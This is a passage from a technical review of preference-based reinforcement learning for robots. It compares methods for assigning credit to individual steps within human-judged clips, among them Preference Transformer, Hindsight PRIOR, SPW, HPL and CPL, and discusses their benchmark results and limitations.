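Suppose the steps reach, grasp and drop have weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the person prefers this clip and the model gave that answer probability p, training pushes up each step's reward with strength (1 − p) · w(t). At p = 0.71, the pushes are 0.03, 0.23 and 0.03, whereas the standard model would push up each reward by 0.29.

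But the policy never receives the weights. After the reward model is trained, the program labels every step in the dataset with r(t) alone. If grasping and holding both have a reward of 1 but weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the grasp counts eight times as much towards the predicted answer, but the policy gets the same reward for each. The weights can help the policy only indirectly, by shaping the rewards the model learns. They could also harm it, if the model gives a decisive moment a high weight instead of a high reward. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in policy training as future work.

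### Results with human answers

Kim and colleagues answered the queries themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, by comparing three-second clips of 100 steps. They trained all the policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm. In the maze task, AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks to a goal. In the manipulation tasks, from the Robosuite simulator, an arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. Each figure below averages eight runs on each of four datasets. The maze and locomotion scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and the manipulation figures are success rates in percent.

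| Tasks | Standard reward model | LSTM, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite manipulation | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

For robot arms, the advantage over the standard model is under two points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The standard model was ahead on one of the four datasets, in which operators of mixed skill lifted a cube. There was little room for improvement, since even the true reward gave only 78.56. Most of the gap in locomotion comes from a single hopping dataset, on which the standard model scored 11.56.

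The maze result is much larger but harder to interpret. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes a bug in this benchmark. The stored data came from attempts with random goals, but the test always uses the same goal. When the test goals were made random too, IQL's average score with the true reward fell from about 61 to 7. The bug affected all the reward models in the table, so the comparison still has some value, but a high score is weaker evidence of an ability to find a goal in a maze than it appears.

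Kim and colleagues also ran the maze tasks with a scripted teacher that weighted all steps equally. This made both of the standard model's assumptions true, but Preference Transformer still scored 50.00 against the standard model's 26.31. So most of its advantage on the maze probably has nothing to do with how people judge clips. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helps the model produce a reward that guides the policy better.

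The double backflip is more convincing evidence that the reward model needs history. A simulated one-legged robot learned the trick online from 300 human answers. The reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned in the air, and an agent with a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, failed to learn it.

### Why later tests disagree

In the 2025 tests by Gao and colleagues on Meta-World, Preference Transformer never succeeded at the sweep task with either 100 or 200 answers, while the standard model succeeded in 40.4 percent of attempts with 100 answers and 23.2 percent with 200. Over all eight tasks, Preference Transformer averaged about 34 percent with 100 answers, against 45 percent for the standard model. But in *PAWS*, published in 2026, Preference Transformer was the strongest of the existing methods on ten Meta-World tasks, averaging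 50.1 percent with 50 answers and 73.5 percent with 500.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2026 tests did not include sweep, and Preference Transformer's lead was small. The next best existing method, which also used IQL but had no step weights, averaged 48.9 and 70.7 percent. On drawer opening, which both teams tested, Preference Transformer trailed the simpler model in three of the four comparisons and matched it in the other. The results do conflict on lever pulling, where it was well behind in 2025 and slightly ahead in 2026.

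The datasets and teachers also differed. Gao and colleagues drew random clips from replay buffers, while the 2026 team mixed equal amounts of behaviour from four policies, ranging from poor to expert. The 2026 team's scripted teacher preferred the clip whose actions the expert policy was more likely to take. Mixing policies this way probably makes it easier to tell which clip is better.

Gao and colleagues suspect that Preference Transformer is too complex for so few answers. That is plausible in general, but it does not fully explain why it scored zero in all ten runs on sweep, which looks more like a systematic failure. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports a similar result with 200 human answers on a hopping dataset, where policies trained on Preference Transformer's rewards learned to stand still.

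Even with the same data and human answers, its scores vary between research groups. On one hopping dataset, Kim and colleagues reported 84.54, the 2023 retest reported 59.7, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reported 74.48. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that either one is better.

### Do weights learned from the same answers add anything?

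Gao and colleagues object that Preference Transformer still learns only from answers about whole clips, which makes its weights hard to interpret. The formula supports this objection because the answers depend only on the products of weights and rewards. In the earlier clip of reach, grasp and drop, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 with a reward of 2.5 for the grasp alone give a score of 2. So do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 with a reward of 2.5 for the drop alone, or equal weights with a reward of 6 for the grasp alone. The answers therefore still leave it unclear which step mattered, and they also can't distinguish a high weight from a high reward.

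Training can also reinforce an accidental choice. In a preferred clip, it shifts weight towards steps whose rewards are already above average, and those steps then receive larger updates. If the drop happens to start with a slightly higher reward than the grasp, it can get more and more of the credit until other comparisons correct this.

The best reply is that a model can make better use of the answers it has without extra information. Many reward functions fit the same answers, and every architecture favours some of them over others. A tendency to concentrate credit on a few steps would help if people really do base their answers on a few moments. The choice of architecture can matter a lot. In the key task, two networks had nearly the same error on whole attempts, but their errors on single steps differed tenfold.

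SARA, a method from Rajaram and colleagues, uses human answers to train a transformer that summarises the preferred clips as a group and separates them from the rejected ones. The reward at each step is the similarity between the attempt so far and the summary of preferred behaviour. On two walking datasets, SARA's rewards had correlations of 0.73 and 0.84 with the benchmark's true step rewards, compared with 0.34 and 0.50 for Preference Transformer's. Both methods used the same answers, so the improvement came from how SARA learned from them. This supports the general argument for a useful constraint, but not the particular constraint in Preference Transformer.

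On two hopping datasets, the correlations for Preference Transformer were only 0.04 and −0.09. Yet its policies scored 74 and 90, and the second score was higher than the 81 that IQL reached with the true reward. A reward that depends on history could guide a policy well without resembling the benchmark's reward. But Gao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that policies can do well on this family of benchmarks even with incorrect rewards, so good scores there are not evidence that the model found the right moments.

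It is also doubtful how much the larger architecture contributes. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) dropped the separate reward model and reported results competitive with transformer-based rewards, with fewer parameters to learn. However, its method did worse on average than Preference Transformer in both sets of Meta-World tests. *PAWS* compared a transformer with a simple network, both with equal step weights. When policy training used single-step values, the transformer scored 44 percent and the simple network 40 percent with 50 answers, but with 500 answers the transformer scored 63 percent and the simple network 67 percent.

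None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the step weights. Even the LSTM in the 2023 experiments differed from Preference Transformer in architecture as well as weighting. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds an estimate of how uncertain each reward is to this kind of reward model, but that estimate doesn't measure how much a step counted. *PAWS* leaves attention-based weighting within clips to future work.

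The direct evidence that the weights match human judgement consists of two plotted maze clips and some videos. In one clip, the weight rises sharply when the robot turns towards the goal, and in the other when it flips over. Those are sensible moments to notice, but Kim and colleagues judged the match by eye. A stronger test would compare the weights over many clips with where people looked or which moments they said decided their answers. It would also train the same transformer with equal weights to see whether the policy got worse.

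## What outside information can show which moments mattered?

When a model learns step weights only from human comparisons, there is no other evidence to check them against. But a robot usually records far more movement than anyone has time to judge, and sometimes an expert has demonstrated the task. Three methods use this material to divide the credit within a clip. Hindsight PRIOR gives more credit to the moments that best predict what happened next, and Search-Based Preference Weighting gives more to the moments most like an expert's. Hindsight Preference Learning uses stored behaviour to estimate how much of a good result was luck. All three beat the standard reward model on average in their own tests, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

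### Attention in a world model

Verma and Metcalf draw on psychological research suggesting that people who judge a behaviour attend only to the parts they need. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, estimates which parts these are using a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from the states and actions so far. They assume that people notice the same steps the network relies on for its predictions.

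The world model is a transformer that predicts the state at the end of a clip by attending to the earlier steps, with attention weights that sum to 1. The weight α(t) is the attention on the state and action at step t, averaged over the network's layers. The world model trains on the replay buffer, so it needs no human answers and no extra robot movement.

The weights affect the rewards through return redistribution. Researchers developed this technique for tasks in which the reward arrives late, and it divides the return among the steps that led to it. When a robot learns from comparisons there is no true return to divide, so Hindsight PRIOR divides the total that the reward model itself predicts:

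target for step t = α(t) · (sum of the predicted rewards in the clip)

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · average of (predicted reward − target)² over the steps

The constant λ brings the two parts to a similar scale. In the earlier drawer example, the reward model gave the three steps of the preferred clip 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.4. If the attention on them is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets are 0.28, 0.84 and 0.28. The extra loss moves reward from the third step to the first two, mostly the second, without changing the total. Unlike Preference Transformer's weights, which are not used to train the policy, these attention weights change the rewards that the policy learns from.

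An earlier version of the idea, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), assigned credit using a second network that predicted the teacher's answers. Unlike the world model, that network added no outside information, because it learned from the same answers as the reward model.

#### Results and controls

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six Meta-World tasks and on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk and run. A scripted teacher made the comparisons, and each figure averages five runs per task. The scores compare each method with SAC trained on the true reward and are averaged over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise a method's score.

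| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

All the competing methods build on PEBBLE. SURF adds answers to comparisons generated by the reward model, and MRN factors the policy's performance into its reward updates.

Hindsight PRIOR's gains over PEBBLE vary a lot by task. It scored 0.69 against 0.51 on sweeping an object into a hole and 0.55 against 0.40 on opening a window, but led by only 0.03 on opening a door and 0.04 on pressing a button. SURF beat it on the two-legged walker, by 0.66 to 0.60, and PEBBLE beat it by 0.01 on the four-legged one, so these scores don't fully support Verma and Metcalf's claim that it matched or beat the other methods on every task.

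The first control experiment replaced the attention weights with equal ones, so that the target for every step was the clip's average reward. This did about as well as PEBBLE, so redistribution by itself does not explain the gain. It is a little surprising that equal weights did no harm, because they pull the rewards towards the flat pattern that other researchers blame for bad policies. Perhaps PEBBLE can still learn good policies from fairly flat rewards on these tasks, or the preference loss was strong enough to counteract the pull.

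A second control gave the reward model information about how the environment behaves, but no step weights. It used a bisimulation loss, which makes the network represent two states similarly if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This control performed better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. Information about how the environment behaves therefore explains part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain, though adding it in a different way might have produced a larger improvement.

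In a third, λ was so large that the preference loss had little effect, and the robot learned nothing useful. The targets are shares of the model's own prediction, so predicting zero reward at every step satisfies them perfectly. Attention can suggest where the credit should go, but the model still needs people's answers to learn whether the behaviour was good or bad.

Verma and Metcalf also tried to sharpen the weights by rescaling the attention to run from 0 to 1 and then applying a softmax. This made no difference, and they conclude that sharpening is unnecessary. But these two steps always make the largest weight about 2.7 times the smallest. That would flatten any attention pattern that was more uneven to begin with, so the test may not have sharpened anything.

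One experiment tested robustness to mistakes by having the scripted teacher answer 10, 20 or 40 percent of the queries wrongly. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every level, and with 20 percent wrong answers it even beat PEBBLE with none. But the experiment covered only window opening, where Hindsight PRIOR already had one of its largest leads with perfect answers. It doesn't show how well Hindsight PRIOR would handle wrong answers on a task like door opening, where the two methods were nearly level.

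There is less evidence that the world model attends to the right moments. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it attended to the point where the character takes off for a jump. That is a sensible moment, but nobody compared the model's attention with what human judges looked at. Verma and Metcalf also acknowledge that different people may find different moments important.

### Rewards that reflect the dynamics

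*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes REED, a method that, like the bisimulation control, gives the reward model knowledge of the dynamics but no step weights. The reward model shares most of its layers with a network that predicts a compressed version of the next state. The shared layers train on every movement in the replay buffer, and a single linear layer on top then learns the reward from the comparisons.

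REED keeps the Bradley-Terry loss, so each answer still adjusts the reward for every step in a clip. But it gives actions with similar consequences similar internal representations, so an answer about one of them also adjusts the rewards for the others.

The effect was large when answers were scarce. In the table, "REED" is whichever of two variants scored better on each task, which slightly overstates its performance. As before, the scores measure performance relative to the true reward, over ten runs.

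| Task | PEBBLE, 50 answers | REED, 50 answers | PEBBLE, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues describe this as the same performance with a tenth of the answers, which is accurate for the four-legged robot but slightly overstated for the other two. They also tested an extra training task based on altered images, which taught the network nothing about dynamics. With 50 answers, this task barely helped, so the gain does not come simply from giving the network more to learn.

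Robot arms benefited less. On a button-pressing task, the more reliable variant scored 0.49 against PEBBLE's 0.37 with 2,500 answers, but the two were level with 10,000. The other variant failed on Meta-World because consecutive states of a slowly moving arm look alike. Its network learned to predict the next state by representing every state identically, so the reward model could not tell states apart.

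Hindsight PRIOR's tests did not include REED, so it is unclear how much Hindsight PRIOR's step weights would add to a strong dynamics-aware reward model. The two papers' scores can't be compared to find out, because PEBBLE by itself scored 0.51 on the sweeping task in one paper and at most 0.28 in the other.

### Closeness to an expert demonstration

A demonstration gives more specific guidance, because it contains the movements that complete the task. Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), the offline method that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs only one. For each step in a clip, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d(t) between them, taking both state and action into account. A softmax turns the distances into step weights:

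w(t) = exp(−d(t)/τ) / (sum of exp(−d(j)/τ) over all steps j in the clip)

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the step closest to the demonstration, and a very large τ makes the weights equal. Of the values Gao and colleagues tried, 0.7 worked best.

If the reach, grasp and drop in the earlier clip have distances of 0.5, 0.1 and 1.2, and τ is 0.7, the three exponentials are 0.49, 0.87 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 1.54, gives weights of 0.32 for the reach, 0.56 for the grasp and 0.12 for the drop.

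The clip's score is the sum of each step's reward multiplied by its weight, so an answer changes the reward for the grasp almost five times as much as the reward for the drop. Preference Transformer uses a similar weighted sum, but SPW sets the weights from the demonstration in advance, so the answers no longer have to show whether a step has a high weight or a high reward.

Weighting steps by their similarity to an expert's demonstration assumes that the most similar steps decided the person's answer, which is doubtful in general. An arm idling near the expert's starting position is also close to the demonstration, so its steps get a high weight.

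#### Results with 100 and 200 answers

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs per task. The table gives success rates in percent. The number before the slash is the rate with 100 answers from the teacher, and the number after it is the rate with 200. LiRE arranges clips into ranked lists. D-REX, which Gao and colleagues adapted to offline learning, uses the demonstration to make additional comparisons in which the expert's behaviour ranks above ordinary behaviour.

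| Task | Standard reward model | LiRE | D-REX, with demonstration | SPW, with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peg-unplug-side | 32.8 / 28.4 | 34.8 / 39.6 | 22.4 / 24.0 | 45.2 / 63.2 |
| box-close | 1.6 / 2.0 | 16.8 / 25.6 | 0.8 / 11.6 | 46.8 / 41.2 |
| sweep | 40.4 / 23.2 | 46.4 / 28.4 | 48.0 / 39.2 | 50.0 / 74.8 |
| sweep-into | 32.4 / 24.8 | 54.8 / 56.0 | 58.0 / 43.2 | 57.6 / 64.4 |
| handle-pull-side | 30.0 / 27.4 | 61.2 / 65.4 | 40.4 / 46.4 | 53.2 / 59.0 |
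| dial-turn | 34.0 / 44.0 | 44.8 / 50.4 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 46.4 / 48.4 |
| drawer-open | 92.4 / 94.8 | 80.0 / 90.0 | 96.4 / 93.6 | 99.2 / 100.0 |
| lever-pull | 98.0 / 95.2 | 94.8 / 93.2 | 66.0 / 58.8 | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| Average | 45.2 / 42.5 | 54.2 / 56.1 | 47.2 / 44.9 | 62.1 / 68.7 |

SPW has the best average by a clear margin, but LiRE beat it on handle-pull-side with both numbers of answers and on dial-turn with 200. Neither LiRE nor the standard model used a demonstration, so comparing their columns with SPW's shows the combined effect of SPW and a demonstration.

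The comparison with D-REX is fairer, and SPW leads it by 15 points with 100 answers and 24 with 200. Gao and colleagues tried two other ways of using the demonstration. One trained the policy to copy the expert first and then learned from comparisons, following *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). It averaged about 41 percent, slightly below the standard model. But the 2018 method was designed for agents that collect their own experience, and a good starting policy probably helps less when all the data already exist. The other trained the reward model on closeness to the expert before training it on any answers, and averaged about 30 percent.

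The demonstration was also very helpful by itself on the sweep task. A method that rewarded closeness to the expert and used no answers succeeded in 54.4 percent of attempts, slightly more than SPW with 100 answers. On box-close, however, this method almost never succeeded, and neither did the standard reward model, which used only the answers. SPW did much better there because it used both the demonstration and the answers.

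Some of SPW's advantage might come from the scale of its scores. In the earlier example, where a flat reward is 0.2 higher at every step of the preferred clip, the standard model already gave the person's answer a probability close to 1, so the answer had little further effect on training. SPW's weights add up to 1, so with the same rewards the clips' scores differ by only 0.2. The probability is then 0.55, and the answer continues to influence training. Gao and colleagues found that equal weights did worse than uneven ones, but they treat equal weights as identical to the standard model. Because SPW's equal weights average the rewards while the standard model adds them up, the test may not separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the scale.

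Gao and colleagues also fed SPW's weights into Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss. With 200 answers, this version averaged 36 percent on three tasks, against 61 percent for SPW and 32 percent for the standard model. The same weights helped much more in the weighted sum than as targets. The researchers suspect that the additional loss conflicts with the preference loss. Hindsight PRIOR itself takes its weights from a world model and learns online with more answers, so this experiment doesn't test it.

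### Averaging over what usually happens next

Neither of these methods allows for luck. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024; not the team behind SPW) illustrate the problem with a gambling task in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can gamble, which leads to a good state 10 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time, or take a safe action that always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average. But in their four example comparisons, three of the five gambles happen to win, and a winning gamble is preferred to the safe action. The standard loss raises the reward for every step in a preferred clip, including the decision to gamble.

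Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL), makes the reward for a step depend on what followed it:

clip score = sum over all steps of r(state, action | the next k steps)

In most experiments k was 5. The reward model can now value a gamble that wins differently from one that loses. But a policy has to choose before it knows the outcome, so HPL then averages over the futures that are likely after each action:

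reward for the policy = average of r(state, action | future) over likely futures

If a winning gamble is worth 1 and a losing one −1, a gamble that wins one time in ten averages 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.8, below the 0 for playing safe. The odds can't come from the judged clips, because three in five of the gambles there won, which would make the average +0.2. HPL instead estimates the odds from the much larger set of behaviour that nobody has judged.

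Five steps of a robot's movement contain too many numbers for HPL to average over possible futures directly. It therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each short future into a code and reconstruct it. Another network learns which codes tend to follow a given state and action. To label a step, HPL draws 20 codes from this network and averages the resulting rewards.

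Gao, Fang and colleagues ran the gambling task 500 times. Both methods predicted every answer correctly in every run, but the standard model gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action in almost half of the runs. HPL consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

However, a wrong reward for one step does not always produce a wrong policy. Suppose the standard model gives 0.5 to gambling, −0.5 to playing safe, 2 to the good state, −2 to the bad one and 0 to the neutral one. These values fit all four answers. The expected total for gambling is 0.5 + 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (−2) = −1.1, still worse than −0.5 for playing safe. Reinforcement learning accounts for the odds when it estimates returns, and Gao, Fang and colleagues accept that it could still find the best policy here. They claim that the better rewards from HPL make this easier and more reliable.

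HPL's clearest success was with a simulated robot hand that has to rotate a pen. With human answers and a small set of human demonstrations as stored data, HPL scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the standard model, 11.2 for Preference Transformer and 78.5 for the true reward. On a second pen dataset, half of which came from a policy that imitated the humans, HPL scored 33.1, well above the other reward models but hardly better than the 31.1 from copying the preferred clips.

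On four hopping and walking datasets, HPL averaged 90.0, Preference Transformer 80.6 and the standard model 77.7. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the standard model had scored 11.56 on a hopping dataset, one of its worst results. The version in this study, which did not allow negative rewards, scored 64.3 on the same dataset. Gao, Fang and colleagues suspect that when rewards can be negative, an offline policy learns to end its attempts early by falling over. Much of what looked like poor credit assignment on that dataset was probably caused by allowing negative rewards.

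HPL was also better than the other methods on most tasks where the judged clips and the unjudged data came from policies of different quality. This is the situation it was designed for, as the gambling example shows.

HPL's weakness is that the futures it averages over come from the behaviour recorded in the data. Suppose the stored attempts include many good grips on a drawer handle, but the robots nearly always let go a moment later. HPL would average over those failures and give the grip a low reward, even though a better policy could go on to open the drawer.

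### A mistake, an accident or an unfamiliar movement

No study has compared the three methods on clips where researchers know the decisive moment, but the methods' formulas imply that they would respond quite differently.

In the first case, a person prefers a clip of reach, grasp, hold to one of reach, grasp, drop because the arm in the second clip made a mistake and dropped the object. The standard loss handles this well. As in the earlier comparison of these two clips, if all rewards start at zero, it changes only two of them, raising the reward for "hold" by 0.5 and lowering the reward for "drop" by 0.5.

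SPW does worse because the expert never drops anything. With the same distances as before, and 0.1 for the hold, the weights are 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 in the preferred clip and 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12 in the rejected clip. "Hold" goes up by 0.20, but "drop", the mistake, goes down by only 0.06, while "grasp", which was good, goes down by 0.09. Other comparisons could correct this, but the weighting makes it harder.

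Hindsight PRIOR may well give the drop a lot of attention, since the object's new position matters for predicting what follows. But attention is never negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign as its predicted total. If the total is −3 and the drop gets 60 percent of the attention, its target is −1.8, which is correctly negative. If the total is +3, the target is +1.8, and the extra loss trains the model to reward the mistake. The human's answers can't prevent this, because they don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. HPL avoids this problem if the bad consequences appear within the next few steps and before the clip ends.

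If an object slips for reasons the robot could not control, only HPL, of the three methods, explicitly averages over the chance of that happening. Hindsight PRIOR cannot predict the slip from earlier steps, but its attention is likely to focus on the state just after the slip, because that state is very informative about the rest of the clip. This probably matches what the person saw, but it does not distinguish bad luck from a bad action. SPW would again put most of the blame on the steps before the slip that the robot performed well. With enough answers, good and bad luck should even out for all three.

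SPW in particular has trouble with movements that the expert did not make. A robot might close a drawer by pushing it with its elbow, or make a perfect grasp in a part of the table where the demonstration never went. These steps would be far from every expert step, so they would get little weight compared with the more familiar steps around them. More demonstrations would help, but they would take more of the expert's time. Hindsight PRIOR and HPL don't use demonstrations, but they do need examples of the movement in their own data. Hindsight PRIOR learns online, so it can pick up a new movement once the robot has tried it a few times, whereas HPL's dataset is fixed, so the movement must already be in it.

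### Learning the environment before the task

A method from 2026 uses unjudged behaviour in a more fundamental way. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes FB-PbRL, which learns how an environment works before it receives any answers. It estimates the successor measure: for each state and action, how often the robot can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Two networks, F and B, approximate this measure:

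expected future visits to state s′ = F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

Each network outputs a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The list z describes a task. After training, the value of an action in that task is F(s, a, z) · z, so switching tasks requires only a new z.

Human comparisons of clips supply this outside information. FB-PbRL represents each clip by the average of B over its states, then searches for the z that best matches the preferred clips and least matches the rejected ones. While the networks stay fixed, this search has a few hundred unknowns and no false optima. The method then adjusts the networks and z together to suit the task.

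Every step in a clip still counts equally, but restricting the possible rewards helps with credit assignment. A separate neural network can fit the answers with almost any pattern of step rewards. Here, the reward must be a simple combination of features that reflect how the robot moves through its environment, which rules out many arbitrary patterns that would fit the same answers.

With 2,000 answers from a scripted teacher and stored data from undirected exploration, FB-PbRL did much better than earlier offline methods on walking and running. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each body. The middle column is for a control that used the same kind of pre-training but learned a standard Bradley-Terry reward.

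| Body | Best earlier offline method | Pre-training with a standard reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Cheetah) | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Two-legged (Walker) | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Four-legged (Quadruped) | 631 | 714 | 847 |

For the first two bodies, most of the improvement also appeared with a standard reward model, so the pre-training probably matters more than the new way of using the answers. For the four-legged body, the new way of using the answers probably matters more. Cutting the answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on the four-legged tasks by only about 10 percent.

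FB-PbRL's advantage was less consistent on manipulation tasks when people answered the comparisons. It scored 89.0 on one pen-rotation dataset, where a method that trains the policy directly from preferences scored 75.1, but on the other it scored 70.2 and that method scored 76.3. It matched LiRE on pressing a button.

FB-PbRL also fails where data are sparse. In a navigation task with four goals, it had the best return for three, between 598 and 927. The fourth goal was in a corner that the exploring agent had rarely visited. For that goal, FB-PbRL had a return of 6, while an earlier method that could choose its own questions had 78.

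*PRIMT* addresses the shortage of useful behaviour by generating additional trajectories in hindsight, with help from foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). An extra loss helps the reward model learn from these trajectories which steps made a difference. In plots along the same trajectories, PRIMT's rewards followed progress on the task more closely than the noisy or highly variable rewards of versions without the full set of hindsight trajectories.

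## Can a policy be trained without credit for single steps?

The methods described so far all look for a good reward for every step, because reinforcement learning needs one. Several others drop the separate reward model, and one of them, PAWS, trains the policy on whole clips without using the value of any single step. With 500 answers, PAWS did better on average in simulation than the methods that rely on step values. It learns by selectively copying recorded behaviour, so it also copies the bad moments of a good clip.

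### Judging clips by regret

Most of these methods begin with a different view of how people compare clips. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret of a step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

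V\*(s) is the return the robot can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts as well as possible. The best action has zero regret, and every worse action has positive regret. An action's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, so no action has an advantage above zero when the policy is already optimal.

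The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and the usual S-shaped curve turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a delivery van that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible return is 45. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and picks up no coins.

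| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: away, two coins | −1 | 42 | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 |
| B: closer, no coins | −3 | 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

A person who judged by total reward would pick A with probability 0.88, while one who judged by regret would pick B with probability 0.98. The choice based on regret seems much closer to what most people would do.

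Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a similar delivery game. The regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54 percent for total reward (0.62) and 50 percent for guessing (0.69). The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. When the researchers learned rewards from small subsets of the answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, while with large subsets both models always did.

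Judging by regret also removes one of the gaps in what comparisons can determine. In the Mountain Car example, a teacher who judged equal-length clips by total reward could not show that the car should hurry, but one who judged by regret would prefer the clip in which the car builds up speed for the climb. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret, covering every possible pair of clips, always determine which policies are best, while answers based on total reward sometimes do not.

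The weak point is that people have to recognise good behaviour. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that a person may not know the best policy and so can't estimate regret. It assumes instead that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they would expect the robot to earn if it carried on in the same way. This assumption also favours the van that drives towards its destination, and it doesn't require the person to know the best policy.

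Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people can be trained to answer in line with either regret or total reward. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, though the effect was significant in only some cases. When people trained on one task moved to a new one, their answers matched neither regret nor total reward, possibly because they were tired from the session. Researchers could therefore choose a model of preferences for their algorithm and train people to answer accordingly, but they may have to repeat the training for each task.

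### Contrastive Preference Learning

An advantage already includes the long-term consequences of an action. The van loses 1 point for each move towards its destination, so a robot that learned only the rewards would still have to work out that the trip is worth the lost points. A robot that learned the advantages could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use this to remove both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, CPL, relies on a result about policies that earn a bonus for staying random, as in SAC. For the best such policy π\*, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

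A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s)

The constant α is the size of the bonus. CPL replaces the advantages in the preference formula with the policy's own log-probabilities, then adjusts the policy until it predicts the human comparisons.

With α = 1 and no discounting, a clip's score is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities. Suppose the current policy gives the three actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the rejected clip 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.15 and 0.10, so the predicted probability of the person's answer is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the rejected clip less likely.

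This also fixes the zero point of the scale, which people's comparisons can't do for a reward model. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the log-probabilities can't all shift by the same constant.

CPL still leaves it unclear which steps in a clip earned the preference. Without discounting, it pushes every step equally hard, as the standard loss does, so a preferred clip of reach, grasp, drop makes dropping the object more likely as well as grasping it. Hejna and colleagues show that many policies can fit a limited set of answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. To discourage those policies, they multiply the rejected clip's score by a factor below 1. This favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions, but it doesn't help determine which of those actions deserved the credit.

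In tests on six Meta-World tasks, a scripted teacher compared 64-step clips by regret. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL, the usual two-stage method, on five tasks. P-IQL first fits a model to the teacher's answers and then trains a policy with IQL. When the policies worked from camera images, the two methods performed about equally well, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

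CPL was strongest when the teacher compared every clip with every other. For 2,500 clips, that is about 3.1 million pairs, too many for a person to judge. CPL did much worse with few answers. In the *PAWS* tests, it succeeded in 42.9 percent of attempts with 50 answers, while behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the answers, succeeded in 46.2 percent.

CPL's results with human answers were uneven. It scored higher than Preference Transformer on one hopping dataset (109.1 against 86.7) but lower on one walking dataset (48.3 against 76.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers for the walking dataset did not follow the regret model, because one person gave them all, following rules planned in advance.

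### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh also drop the reward network, but they keep the critic. Rearranging the rule that trains the critic gives the reward that it implies:

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ · V(next state)

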